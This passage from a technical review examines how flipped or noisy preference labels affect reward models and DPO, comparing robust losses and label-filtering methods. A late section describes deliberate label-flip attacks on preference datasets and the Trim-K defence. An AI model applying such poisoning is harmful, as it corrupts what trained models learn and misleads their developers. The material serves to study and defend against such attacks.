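As the reward signal weakened, scores tracked length more closely. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, peaked at 0.39. A rank correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the ordering unexplained, so Wu's conclusion that a model trained on pure noise orders responses by length is too strong. Random swaps favour long and short responses equally, so the length bias at 50% must come from the model or the training procedure, not the labels.

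One of Wu's results is hard to reconcile with the derivation. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, this time on either the pairs with the largest reward gaps or those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the smallest-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal and changed DeBERTa's order on 40% of test pairs, while swapping them on the largest-gap pairs left the signal largely intact and changed the order on 23%.

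Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. We would expect the opposite, because the label on a near tie carries little information, whereas a wrong label on a clear pair is badly misleading. A pair whose scores are equal does push on them about ten times as hard as a correctly labelled pair whose scores differ by 3, but a mislabelled pair with the same difference pushes harder than both. Wu's finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

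### Random and shifted grades

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar experiment with HelpSteer2's seven-level labels, which run from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Average accuracy was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with 25% replaced, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%.

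The drop of 8.6 points in accuracy after half the labels were randomly replaced is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because many random labels still favor the right response. For a pair with a clear preference, a random label favors the right response three times in seven, the wrong one three times in seven, and neither once in seven. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of preferences and turns another 7% into ties. At a similar rate of reversal, Wu's DeBERTa lost only 2.5 points. Noise in Wu's test labels could explain part of the difference, though the two experiments also used different models, data and training losses.

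Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels up or down by one level. Accuracy stayed at 0.846 even when they shifted every label. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference, so this shows that the method tolerates imprecise grades but not that it tolerates flipped labels.

They used a single random seed, and the scores for individual categories seem to vary considerably between runs. On reasoning questions, for example, the model trained entirely on random labels scored 0.668, higher than the 0.619 scored by the model with half its labels replaced. They did not train a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on the same corrupted data, so it is unclear how much their seven-level loss contributed to the robustness.

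### How much data it takes to outweigh random errors

With enough data, random errors largely cancel out. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, calculate how much data this takes for DPO and related methods. They analyse a model after a limited number of training steps, as in practice, rather than one that has fully minimised its loss. In their simplified setting, the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters on a sphere. The two clusters call for opposite answers, and a random share ε of the labels is wrong.

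The first training step alone gives a rough estimate of how much more data is needed when some labels are flipped. This step adds up the pushes from all N labeled pairs. Correct and flipped labels push in opposite directions, so at a flip rate of ε the net push is proportional to (1 − 2ε)N. The random variation in this sum is proportional to √N. To keep the ratio of net push to random variation constant, N has to grow as 1 / (1 − 2ε)². Compared with clean data, a flip rate of 30% requires about 6 times as many pairs, 40% requires 25 times as many, and 45% requires 100 times as many.

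Im and Li's full result depends on the flip rate in the same way. When the clusters are tight and well separated, the error rate on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate nears one half, and with more data it stays there at flip rates even closer to one half. Looser clusters require more data. As the flip rate approaches one half, the error rate rises roughly linearly towards 50%.

They checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's behavioural test sets with up to half of the labels flipped. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the set about "willingness to make acausal trades" than on the one about "desire to remove safety precautions". The two kinds of statement in the first set lie much further apart in the model's representations. But classifying short statements is much simpler than judging two long answers, where the relevant difference may be one wrong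 number.

Im and Li expect their result to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies between examples. It can't hold when annotators usually get one recognisable kind of pair wrong, because more data then only reinforces the error.

### From rewards to the language model

If the reward gaps shrink but the order stays the same, the harm to the language model is limited. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the top-scoring one will still pick the same one. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, smaller gaps have much the same effect as a heavier penalty, so the model changes less than it should.

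Chen and colleagues give a formula for the size of this effect. Ideal DPO or reinforcement learning multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by (P / (1 − P))^(1/β), where P is the recorded preference for A. With β = 0.1 and faithful labels at P = 0.7, the ratio grows about 4,800-fold. At P = 0.58 it grows only 25-fold. At P = 0.46 it shrinks to a fifth, so training favours the worse response. *PLC-DPO* (2026) notes that in DPO a flipped pair acts directly on the language model.

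The experimental evidence for this step is thinner than for reward models. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train 770-million-parameter models for summarisation and dialogue, flipping up to 50% of the labels. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels and also judged the results. Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This slow, then steep decline resembles Im and Li's prediction. The trained models won more than half of the comparisons at a flip rate of 45%, but less than half at 50%.

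Gao and colleagues also tried noise that falls mostly on close pairs, and it did about as much harm as random flips at the same overall rate. Every label in Gao's simulation was still more likely to be right than wrong, whereas Wu reversed every label in the selected group. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict Wu's finding about close pairs.

Wu tested the effect on output by selecting responses rather than training a language model. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained at different swap rates picked the best from sets of up to 64. Another reward model, trained on the original labels, scored the selected responses. Scores improved by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained on unswapped labels, and by almost nothing when 50% of its training labels were swapped. Because the scoring model was also trained on HH-RLHF,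 the test can't detect errors that were already in that dataset.

The reward models' scores for the responses they selected rose with the number of candidates, even when 50% of the labels were swapped. The highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of four even when the numbers are random, so a developer can't take a rising reward score as proof of better responses.

Neither study ran reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on flipped labels, where the language model has many chances to find responses that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* asserts that reinforcement learning amplifies label errors but does not measure this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found in a simulated setting that exploitation of the reward model tends to decrease over successive rounds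 when developers retrain it on new feedback. New labels should help correct random or memorised errors. But if annotators keep making the same mistake on the same kind of pair, each new round will teach the reward model the same wrong order.

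## Adjusting the training loss for flipped labels

The standard pairwise loss treats every recorded label as correct. A developer who expects some labels to be wrong can instead train with a loss that allows for errors, without identifying the wrong labels.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains on both orders of each pair at once. The recorded order gets most of the weight and the reverse order gets the rest:

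smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(recorded order) + ε × loss(reverse order)

Eric Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, and others have used it to train reward models. Suppose the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one and the flip rate ε is 0.2. The standard loss is 0.127 for the recorded order and 2.127 for the reverse, so the smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.527.

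The standard loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where σ(gap) = 0.8. Beyond that point, training narrows the gap again. If a model memorises a flipped label, pushing the pair more than 1.39 points in the wrong direction therefore increases the loss on that pair.

Smoothing, though, adds to the shrinkage that random flips cause rather than undoing it. In the earlier example, 30% flips made the recorded preference 0.58 and reduced the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.32. Smoothing with ε = 0.3 mixes in the reverse order a second time, so the fitted preference becomes 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.532 and the gap falls to 0.13.

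### The unbiased loss of robust DPO

To remove this bias, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reverse-order term instead of adding it, then rescale:

unbiased loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded order) − ε × loss(reverse order)] / (1 − 2ε)

With the same gap of 2 and flip rate of 0.2, this is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6 = −0.540. A negative loss looks odd, but the formula only makes sense as an average over correct and flipped labels. If the label on this pair is flipped, the recorded order conflicts with the scores and the loss is (0.8 × 2.127 − 0.2 × 0.127) / 0.6 = 2.794. The label is correct four times in five, so the average is

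0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127

which is the standard loss on a clean label. The same cancellation happens at every gap and every flip rate below one half.

During training, the unbiased loss adds ε / (1 − 2ε), here 0.333, to the pull of every label (the size of the loss's slope), whether the label is correct or flipped. Among 100 similar pairs with 20 flipped labels, this adds a net pull of (80 − 20) × 0.333 = 20 in the right direction, which exactly offsets the reduction caused by the flipped labels.

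The correction requires the right value of ε. Some of the shrinkage remains if ε is too low, and the correction overshoots if it is too high. For example, if no labels are flipped but ε is set to 0.2, a true preference of 0.7 becomes a fitted preference of 0.83. With the same setting, if annotators favour one response 90% of the time, the loss falls without limit as the gap widens, however much data there is, because a 20% flip rate could never produce so large a majority. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known, and in practice tune it by cross-validation. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues chose ε from a short grid of values and found that methods assuming a positive flip rate can lose accuracy.

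Even with the right ε, the unbiased loss varies widely from pair to pair. At a gap of 2, the loss on a single pair has a standard deviation of 1.3 when the flip rate is 20%, 4.9 at 40% and about 10 at 45%. Multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out, but it shrinks the useful signal by the same factor. For a simplified class of models, they prove that robust DPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data as standard DPO needs with clean labels. The rough estimate for uncorrected training has the same factor, so the unbiased loss restores the size of the gaps but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to outweigh the flips. For neural networks, their error bound also contains a term that does not vanish with more data.

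The unbiased loss also has no lower bound on a single pair. Under the standard loss, the gradient with respect to the gap shrinks to zero as the gap grows. Under the unbiased loss with ε = 0.2, its size never drops below 0.333, so a model that can treat each pair separately can lower its loss indefinitely by widening the gap, and it will do so for flipped labels too. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that updates on flipped pairs go more strongly in the wrong direction, and rely on the correct labels to outnumber them. That works when what the model learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs, but less well when the model memorises pairs one by one.

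In the main experiment, GPT-2-large continued film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive reviews. The researchers kept 10,000 training pairs with a clear difference in reward and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, as high as standard DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, standard DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, reached 0.83. When the researchers instead trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, the unbiased loss gave 0.94, smoothing 0.87 and the standard loss 0.78. Smoothing therefore did worse than the standard loss in DPO but better with a separate reward model.

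These conditions suit the method well because the flips were random and the researchers set their rate. Robust DPO had a smaller advantage on Anthropic's dialogue data, with ε set to 0.1. It improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for standard DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

A more recent loss tolerates an overestimate of the flip rate. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proposes

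loss = −log[ (exp(gap) + a) / (exp(gap) + 1) ]

and proves that the optimal solution stays unbiased if the true flip rate is anywhere between zero and the assumed one. For any a between 0 and 1, this loss stays between 0 and −log a, so a single flipped label can't dominate training.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses don't require a flip rate at all. For Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses that satisfy

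loss(z) + loss(−z) = K

for every reward gap z, where K is a constant. One example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z). It is 0.119 at a gap of 2 and 0.881 at a gap of −2, and the two values add up to 1, as they do at any other gap. The standard loss fails the condition, because the corresponding sum is 2.254 at a gap of 2 but 1.386 at a gap of 0.

If a share ε of labels is flipped, we can substitute K − loss(z) for loss(−z) in the average:

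(1 − ε) × loss(z) + ε × loss(−z) = (1 − 2ε) × loss(z) + εK

If the flip rate is below one half, random flips multiply the average loss by a positive number and add a constant. The same scores therefore give the lowest average loss on flipped labels as on clean ones.

In the earlier example with 90 correct and 10 flipped labels, the gap stopped growing at 2.2 under the standard loss. The sigmoid loss is equally steep at z and −z, so a flipped label and a correct one produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions, and the 90 correct labels outweigh the 10 flipped ones at every gap.

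The learned reward also ranks responses in the right order. If a share P of faithful labels favours response A over response B, the average sigmoid loss is P + (1 − 2P) σ(gap), where the gap is A's score minus B's. When P is above one half, the loss falls as the gap grows, so minimising it ranks A above B. Nishimori and colleagues prove the general result for a broad class of losses, assuming that any two responses can appear together in the data. They also prove that a reward with the right order is enough for training to improve on the starting model. But the guarantee applies only with unlimited data, and they don't establish how large the improvement will be.

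Training fully on the sigmoid loss would erase differences in the size of the gaps. The average loss keeps falling as the gap goes to infinity, whether P is 0.55 or 0.99, whereas the standard loss on clean labels reaches its minimum at gaps of 0.2 and 4.6 respectively. A fully trained model would therefore treat a near tie like an obvious win, which matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward has to be weighed against the penalty for drift. In practice, training stops long before that, and some information about size survives. The average gradient is proportional to 2P − 1, so the gap on the clear pair at first grows about ten times as fast as the gap on the near tie.

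The sigmoid loss also flattens when the scores strongly contradict the label. At a gap of −6, its slope is only 0.002, compared with 0.998 for the standard loss. This protects a correct ranking from a flipped label, but it makes a confident misranking just as hard to change with a correct label.

Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to annotators whose error rate depends on whether the first or the second response is better. They prove that the two error rates are equivalent to a single average rate, because swapping the responses also swaps the label. The proof requires error rates below one half, so it does not cover one of their examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer. This annotator flips the label on every pair where that answer is worse, and no symmetric loss can recover the right order for those pairs.

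The researchers first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 30% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss ranked 80.9% of test pairs correctly and the standard loss 66.2%. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs each from Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback, and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with fixed responses to the same prompts. With 40% of labels flipped, models trained with the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons on Anthropic's data and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, while those trained with standard DPO won 79.6% and 55.5%.

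The sigmoid loss had much of this lead before the researchers flipped any labels. Its lead grew from 3.0 points to 5.2 on UltraFeedback after the flips, and from 1.3 to 2.5 on Anthropic's data. The original labels also contain errors, which might explain the initial lead, but the sigmoid loss may also suit these datasets for reasons unrelated to noise.

Robust DPO did no better than standard DPO in this experiment, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. That result needs some caution because the formula in the paper's appendix adds the reverse-order term for robust DPO instead of subtracting it, which would turn the method into a rescaled form of label smoothing. This may be only a misprint, since the appendix also swaps the two weights in the formula for conservative DPO, and code with the weights swapped would have failed badly on unflipped labels. The journal version,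 *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), claims only "competitive or higher performance" than existing robust methods at high noise.

### A flip probability for each pair

Every loss so far relies on errors being spread evenly. Xu and colleagues designed Flipping-Aware DPO for errors that depend on a pair's content. The method gives each pair x its own flip probability ε(x) and trains on the probability of the label as recorded:

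loss = −log[ (1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x) (1 − p) ]

Here p is the model's probability that a faithful label would match the recorded one. With a gap of 2 and a flip probability of 0.2, the loss is −log 0.728 = 0.317.

The table compares the five losses at ε = 0.2. "Pull" is how strongly the label widens the gap in favour of the chosen response. A negative value means the label narrows that gap.

| Loss | Value, gap of 2 | Value, gap of −2 | Pull, gap of 2 | Pull, gap of −2 |
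|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Smoothed | 0.527 | 1.727 | −0.081 | 0.681 |
| Unbiased | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.453 | 1.214 |
| Sigmoid | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Flipping-aware | 0.317 | 1.304 | 0.086 | 0.232 |

Under the flipping-aware loss, a label that conflicts with the scores produces a gradient about a quarter as large as under the standard loss. The gradient is zero at a flip probability of 0.5 and reverses above 0.5, so the model then learns the opposite of the recorded label. The method can therefore correct a class of pairs that annotators usually get wrong, which no single flip rate below 0.5 can do.

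A logistic regression estimates the flip probability from six features of the pair: the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and implicit rewards. None of these features depends on which response the annotator chose.

Training begins with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, since models tend to fit wrong labels late. It then alternates between updating the flip model for several steps with the language model fixed and updating the language model with the flip model fixed.

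Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the same model minimises this loss on flipped labels and the standard loss on clean labels. The proof assumes that the flip probabilities are accurate and that none is exactly 0.5. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters, assuming the language model's preference probabilities are already correct. Each proof relies on one model being correct to establish a result about the other, so neither shows that the alternating procedure will find the right answer when both models start out wrong.

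The warm-up matters a great deal. With 20% of labels flipped in HH_Golden, a dataset with large quality differences between chosen and rejected responses, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

For their main experiment, Xu and colleagues simulated errors that depend on content. They generated a random logistic model over the same kinds of features and reversed every label with a predicted flip probability of at least 0.8, adjusting the model to reach the share of reversed labels they wanted. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, Pythia-1B ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly after Flipping-Aware DPO and 51.9% after standard DPO. Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% and 65.0% correctly, and its win rates against the starting model were 68.5% and 56.1%.

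The gains in written output were sometimes smaller. Pythia-1B's win rate on UltraFeedback was 69.8% with the method and 64.4% with standard DPO, a difference of 5.4 points, compared with a 19-point gap in accuracy.

This simulation favours the method, because a logistic model on the pair's features determined which labels were reversed. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving their flip model only the length features, but the errors still followed a pattern that it could partly learn. Real carelessness may depend on things these features don't capture, such as whether the annotator checked the second dose. When the researchers added no flips to UltraFeedback, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for standard DPO. Even this result is little evidence about human mistakes, since a language model produced those labels.

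### Can noisy labels reveal the flip rate?

A basic objection to estimating flip rates from the labels being corrected is that different flip rates can produce the same labels. If annotators prefer response A in 73% of comparisons, the true preference for A could be 0.73 with no flips, 0.88 with a flip rate of 0.2, or 0.12 with a flip rate of 0.8. Collecting more labels will not settle which is right.

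A developer can use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a single flip rate. The estimate is the rate that best explains the ceiling on recorded preferences, or the one that makes the gaps between responses additive again. But this works only if people's error-free choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, the estimate will count some of their real preferences as errors.

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) made an estimate of this kind in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*. Physics and materials researchers compared the electronic structures of pairs of crystals and chose the better one in each pair, giving 3,504 labels. Okabe and colleagues fitted a reward model to four fifths of the comparisons and estimated the flip rate on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every comparison had been held out. They used held-out comparisons because the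 reward model fitted its training labels almost perfectly, including the flipped ones, so an estimate from those labels would be too low.

Okabe and colleagues estimated a flip rate of about 5%. The experts' votes disagreed with a hand-written score for the same property 21% of the time, which the researchers attribute mostly to a criterion the experts share rather than to mistakes. They accept that the flip rate can be identified only if it is below one half. To check the estimator, they computed labels from the hand-written score, reversed up to 20% of them at random and gave it only the corrupted labels. This tests the method only on random noise. If the experts shared a mistaken habit, the reward model would learn it as part of their preference, and the estimated flip rate would stay low.

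Nishimori and colleagues use a loss that doesn't require the flip rate, but they still have to assume that the rate is below one half. Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation, which works if the held-out labels are clean. If those labels are as noisy as the rest, the choice of ε depends on the same modelling assumptions as before.

For flip probabilities that vary between pairs, Xu and colleagues assume that no feature is redundant and argue that the data then determine the parameters of the flip model. That holds once the true preferences are known, but without them the loss can't separate preferences from errors, because replacing every preference p with 1 − p and every flip probability ε with 1 − ε leaves it unchanged. Only the warm-up steers training towards one solution, by treating the recorded labels as correct at the start. If most annotators chose the long answer with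 the wrong dose time, the warm-up would train the model to rate that answer higher, and the flip model would be unlikely to identify those labels as errors.

Having several annotators doesn't remove this ambiguity alone. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) estimates a reward together with a level of trust in each expert, which can be negative for someone who tends to choose the worse option. It proves that comparisons determine these quantities only up to a rescaling and shift, and that whether training finds the true ranking or its reverse depends on the starting values. Training therefore starts with all rewards equal and the same trust in everyone, so that a reliable majority moves the first update in the right direction. This again assumes that most of the labels are right.

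Clean labels would provide the missing information, and estimating a single flip rate takes relatively few. If careful experts relabelled about 700 randomly chosen pairs, a developer could estimate a 20% flip rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimating separate rates for long answers, technical questions or other kinds of pair would take a similar-sized sample for each. The experts would also have to check both dose times.

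## Detecting suspect labels and removing, reweighting or reversing them

Most of the losses described so far apply the same correction to every label. A developer can instead look for the labels most likely to be wrong and treat them differently. The search relies on the fact that models tend to fit general patterns before individual wrong labels, so a flipped label often still conflicts with the model's scores partway through training.

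Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several passes and recorded each pair's average loss, how much that loss varied, and how often the model's scores agreed with the label. Most pairs had a low, steady loss. In one of them, a user asks whether the assistant approves of littering, and "put your trash in a bin" was labelled better than an indifferent reply. Other pairs kept a high loss, and the scores rarely agreed with their labels. In one of these, advice on where to hide evidence was labelled better than a refusal. In a third group, the loss varied widely and agreement was close to chance. The researchers read these pairs and found many in which people would struggle to tell the two responses apart.

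They then trained reward models on half the data at a time, selected from each group, and used them for reinforcement learning. The half with low, steady losses produced a better language model than the full dataset, so the labels left out did more harm than good on average. But a high loss shows only that a label departs from the general pattern. The label on hiding evidence may be a mistake, or it may come from a worker who was judging helpfulness alone.

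### Dropping, down-weighting and reversing

A developer can drop a suspect pair, keep it at a lower weight, or reverse its label. The best choice depends on how often suspect labels are wrong.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 similar pairs have flipped labels. A detector flags 200 pairs, of which 140 are flipped and 60 are correctly labeled. By the rough rule from the section on random flips, N labels with a flip rate of ε give about as much information as (1 − 2ε)²N clean ones.

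| Treatment of flagged pairs | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 800 | 200 | 360 |
| Halve the weight | 800, of which 60 at half weight | 200, of which 140 at half weight | 482 |
| Drop | 740 | 60 | 578 |
| Reverse | 880 | 120 | 578 |

Dropping and reversing suspect labels work equally well here because the detector is right 70% of the time. Reversing is better above that accuracy and dropping is better below it. Dropping still improves on leaving the labels alone until the detector's accuracy falls to about 34%, while reversing becomes harmful below 50%.

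This calculation treats the pairs as interchangeable, which understates the danger of reversing labels. Suppose the 60 wrongly flagged pairs are all of one kind, and the dataset has only 20 other pairs of that kind, all correctly labelled. If the flagged pairs are dropped, the model can still learn the right order from the other 20. Reversing them instead creates 60 wrong labels, which outnumber the 20 correct ones, so the model learns the wrong order.

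The harm from wrongly reversing a label also depends on why the label looked suspect. It is small if the two responses are nearly tied but substantial if one is clearly better. Winsorized DPO, introduced in March 2026, treats different kinds of noise differently. It is named after winsorizing, a statistical technique that caps extreme values instead of deleting them.

### Early methods

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used several reward models trained on the same data to detect suspect labels. For each pair, the researchers averaged the models' reward gaps, meaning the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. They reversed labels whose average was clearly negative, since the models together favoured the rejected response, and softened labels whose average was near zero. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in a single training run, but the models share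 any bias in the labels because they are all trained on them.

PerpCorrect, also from 2024, compares the perplexity of the two responses, which measures how improbable each text is under a language model. It first trains a language model on a small set of clean pairs. If the chosen response has much higher perplexity under that model than the rejected one, the method treats the label as flipped and reverses it. It then adds the pairs it can sort with confidence to the training data for the next round.

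### Two reward models that select each other's data

Before proposing their own filter, Zhang and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on flipped labels, which the studies of random flips described earlier had not done. With 30% of labels flipped, the language model's responses got worse late in training, according to a separate, larger reward model. With unflipped labels, they kept improving. The language model trained with flipped labels won 48.7% of its comparisons, compared with 74.3% for the one trained with unflipped labels.

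Their method, collaborative reward modelling, trains two reward models side by side. It needs a set of preference pairs and an assumed flip rate, and works as follows:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, the method sorts the pairs by reward gap, with the largest gaps in favour of the chosen response first.
2. For every pair in a batch, each model computes σ(gap), its probability for the recorded label.
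3. Each model selects the pairs with the highest probabilities. The share it selects is one minus the flip rate, so with a batch of 64 and a flip rate of 40%, it selects 38 pairs.
4. Each model trains on the other model's selection, using the standard pairwise loss. The remaining pairs have no effect on it during this pass but return in the next.

The exchange in the last step is meant to prevent a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. A model that selects its own data keeps the pairs whose labels match its current ranking, so an early error can persist. In the researchers' tests, this self-selecting version did worse than the version with the exchange.

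The sorting step may make the filter less effective. If the batches follow the sorted order, as the published pseudocode suggests, the last ones consist mainly of suspect pairs, yet each model keeps 60% of every batch. If sorting separated the flipped labels perfectly, the filter would keep 60% of both the flipped and the correct pairs, leaving the flip rate unchanged. However, removing the sorting step lowered accuracy, so the actual code may mix the batches.

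They tested the method on 3-billion-parameter reward models. When trained on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, models using the method scored 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, against 64.4% for a standard reward model. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, their accuracy was only slightly higher than the standard model's, at 61.1% against 60.0%.

It is unclear how much of the RewardBench gain comes from removing the added flips. The gain was 9.9 points with 40% of labels flipped, but 11.1 points with none. HH-RLHF has many doubtful labels of its own, which the filter may also have removed. On Skywork-Reward, a more carefully curated dataset, the gain rose from 2.3 points without flips to 9.4 with 20% flipped and 8.8 with 40%, as we would expect if the filter removes flipped labels.

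The 9.9-point gain also depends heavily on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.2%. No other category improved by more than 4 points, and two got worse. If we weight RewardBench's four categories equally, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points.

Results on written output are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to DPO by using the language model's implicit rewards to select pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, this raised the win rate against a fixed set of responses from 70% to 80% for helpfulness and from 29% to 43% for summaries. Without added flips, the gains were only 4 points for helpfulness and 1 point for summaries.

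### Checking a label against similar responses

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* checks labels against similar responses instead of a second model. Its method, SelectiveRM, uses ratings of single responses rather than preference pairs. The researchers turned each rating into a label of good or bad, and used an existing reward model to represent each prompt and response as a vector, so that similar texts lie close together. They then trained a small network to predict the label from the vector.

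Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Here the method matches recorded labels with the network's predictions. Matching the label on response i with the prediction for response j costs

squared distance between i and j + loss of prediction j on label i

Suppose a response labelled "bad" lies among similar responses that the network predicts are 90% likely to be good. Matching the label with one of these predictions incurs a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.3. Matching it with a response that the network predicts is bad avoids most of that loss, but if the nearest such response is at a squared distance of 3, adding that distance makes the total higher than 2.3. A "good" label on the same response would incur a loss of only about 0.1.

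Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including those that match poorly. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the labels and chooses the matching with the smallest total mismatch, so the "bad" label in this example would probably be left out. The network trains on the matched labels, and the method repeats the matching as the predictions change. The researchers set the share by subtracting Cleanlab's noise estimate from one, so the estimate's weaknesses also affect the method.

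With 20% of the training labels flipped, the mean squared error on unaltered test labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out. A version that left labels out but ignored the distance between responses had an error of 0.065 on HelpSteer.

The researchers also used the reward models for a short run of reinforcement learning. On one set of adversarial prompts, the share of safe responses from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 72.7% to 74.5%, and on another it rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

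The paper argues that error rates vary from response to response, but the flip rates it specifies for its tests depend only on whether a label is good or bad. It also acknowledges that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. This assumption may fail when a small detail decides the label. In the tablet example, an answer ending in "11 pm" and one ending in "10 pm" would have almost the same vector, so a correct "bad" label on the wrong answer could look like an error.

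### Limiting the damage from deliberate flips

An attacker who can alter a preference dataset can choose which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, a defence that removes the pairs where a flip would do the most damage rather than trying to find the flipped labels.

The method relies on the fact that, under the DPO loss, a correct label and a flipped label pull on the same pair in opposite directions, with strengths that always add up to 1. Flipping a label therefore changes its pull by the same amount whatever the current scores.

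Yang and colleagues mainly study log-linear models, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, flipping the label on a pair changes its gradient by

β × (features of chosen response − features of rejected response)

The length of this vector measures the possible damage. A developer can calculate it before training, and it is the same whichever response the label marks as chosen. Trim-K ranks all pairs by this length and removes the top K, where K is the largest number of labels the attacker could have flipped. Any remaining flip can do no more damage than the highest-ranked pair left in the data. A softer version keeps the top pairs but gives them less weight.

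The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 pairs from SHP, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured how far each trained model's preferences among 100 candidate responses diverged from those of a model trained on the original labels, where zero means no difference. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for standard DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K.

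That attack is the ideal case for Trim-K, because the defender removes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and trimming an unattacked dataset by the same amount gave the same figure. Against random flips, the divergence was 0.039 with Trim-K and 0.041 without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

Trim-K alone also failed against an attacker who chose label flips to push the model towards a particular target. Its final parameters were slightly further from the clean model's than standard DPO's were. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped more. With that penalty, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118.

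Trim-K suits a developer who fears tampering and can put an upper bound on how much has occurred. It is less suited to ordinary annotation errors because it removes pairs with very dissimilar responses, whether or not their labels look doubtful. It would probably keep the tablet pair if the two answers had similar features.

### Hard pairs that look like flipped ones

The main objection to filtering by loss is that a correct label on a difficult pair can have about as high a loss as a flipped label. Suppose a careful annotator had correctly marked the short answer as better in the tablet example. A partly trained reward model that has learned to favour fuller answers might score the long one 2 points higher. The correct label would then have the same loss as a flipped label on an easy pair with a gap of 2, and a filter would remove the pair that could teach the model to check the times.

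Whether dropping flagged labels helps depends on how many labels are flipped to begin with. Suppose a filter flags 80% of flipped labels and 15% of correct ones, because some correctly labeled pairs are hard. If 20% of the labels in a dataset are flipped, 57% of the flagged labels are flipped. In that case, 1,000 labels are as useful as 360 clean ones, and dropping the flagged labels raises that number to about 569. If only 2% are flipped, just 10% of the flagged labels are flipped, and dropping them lowers the number from 922 to about 821.

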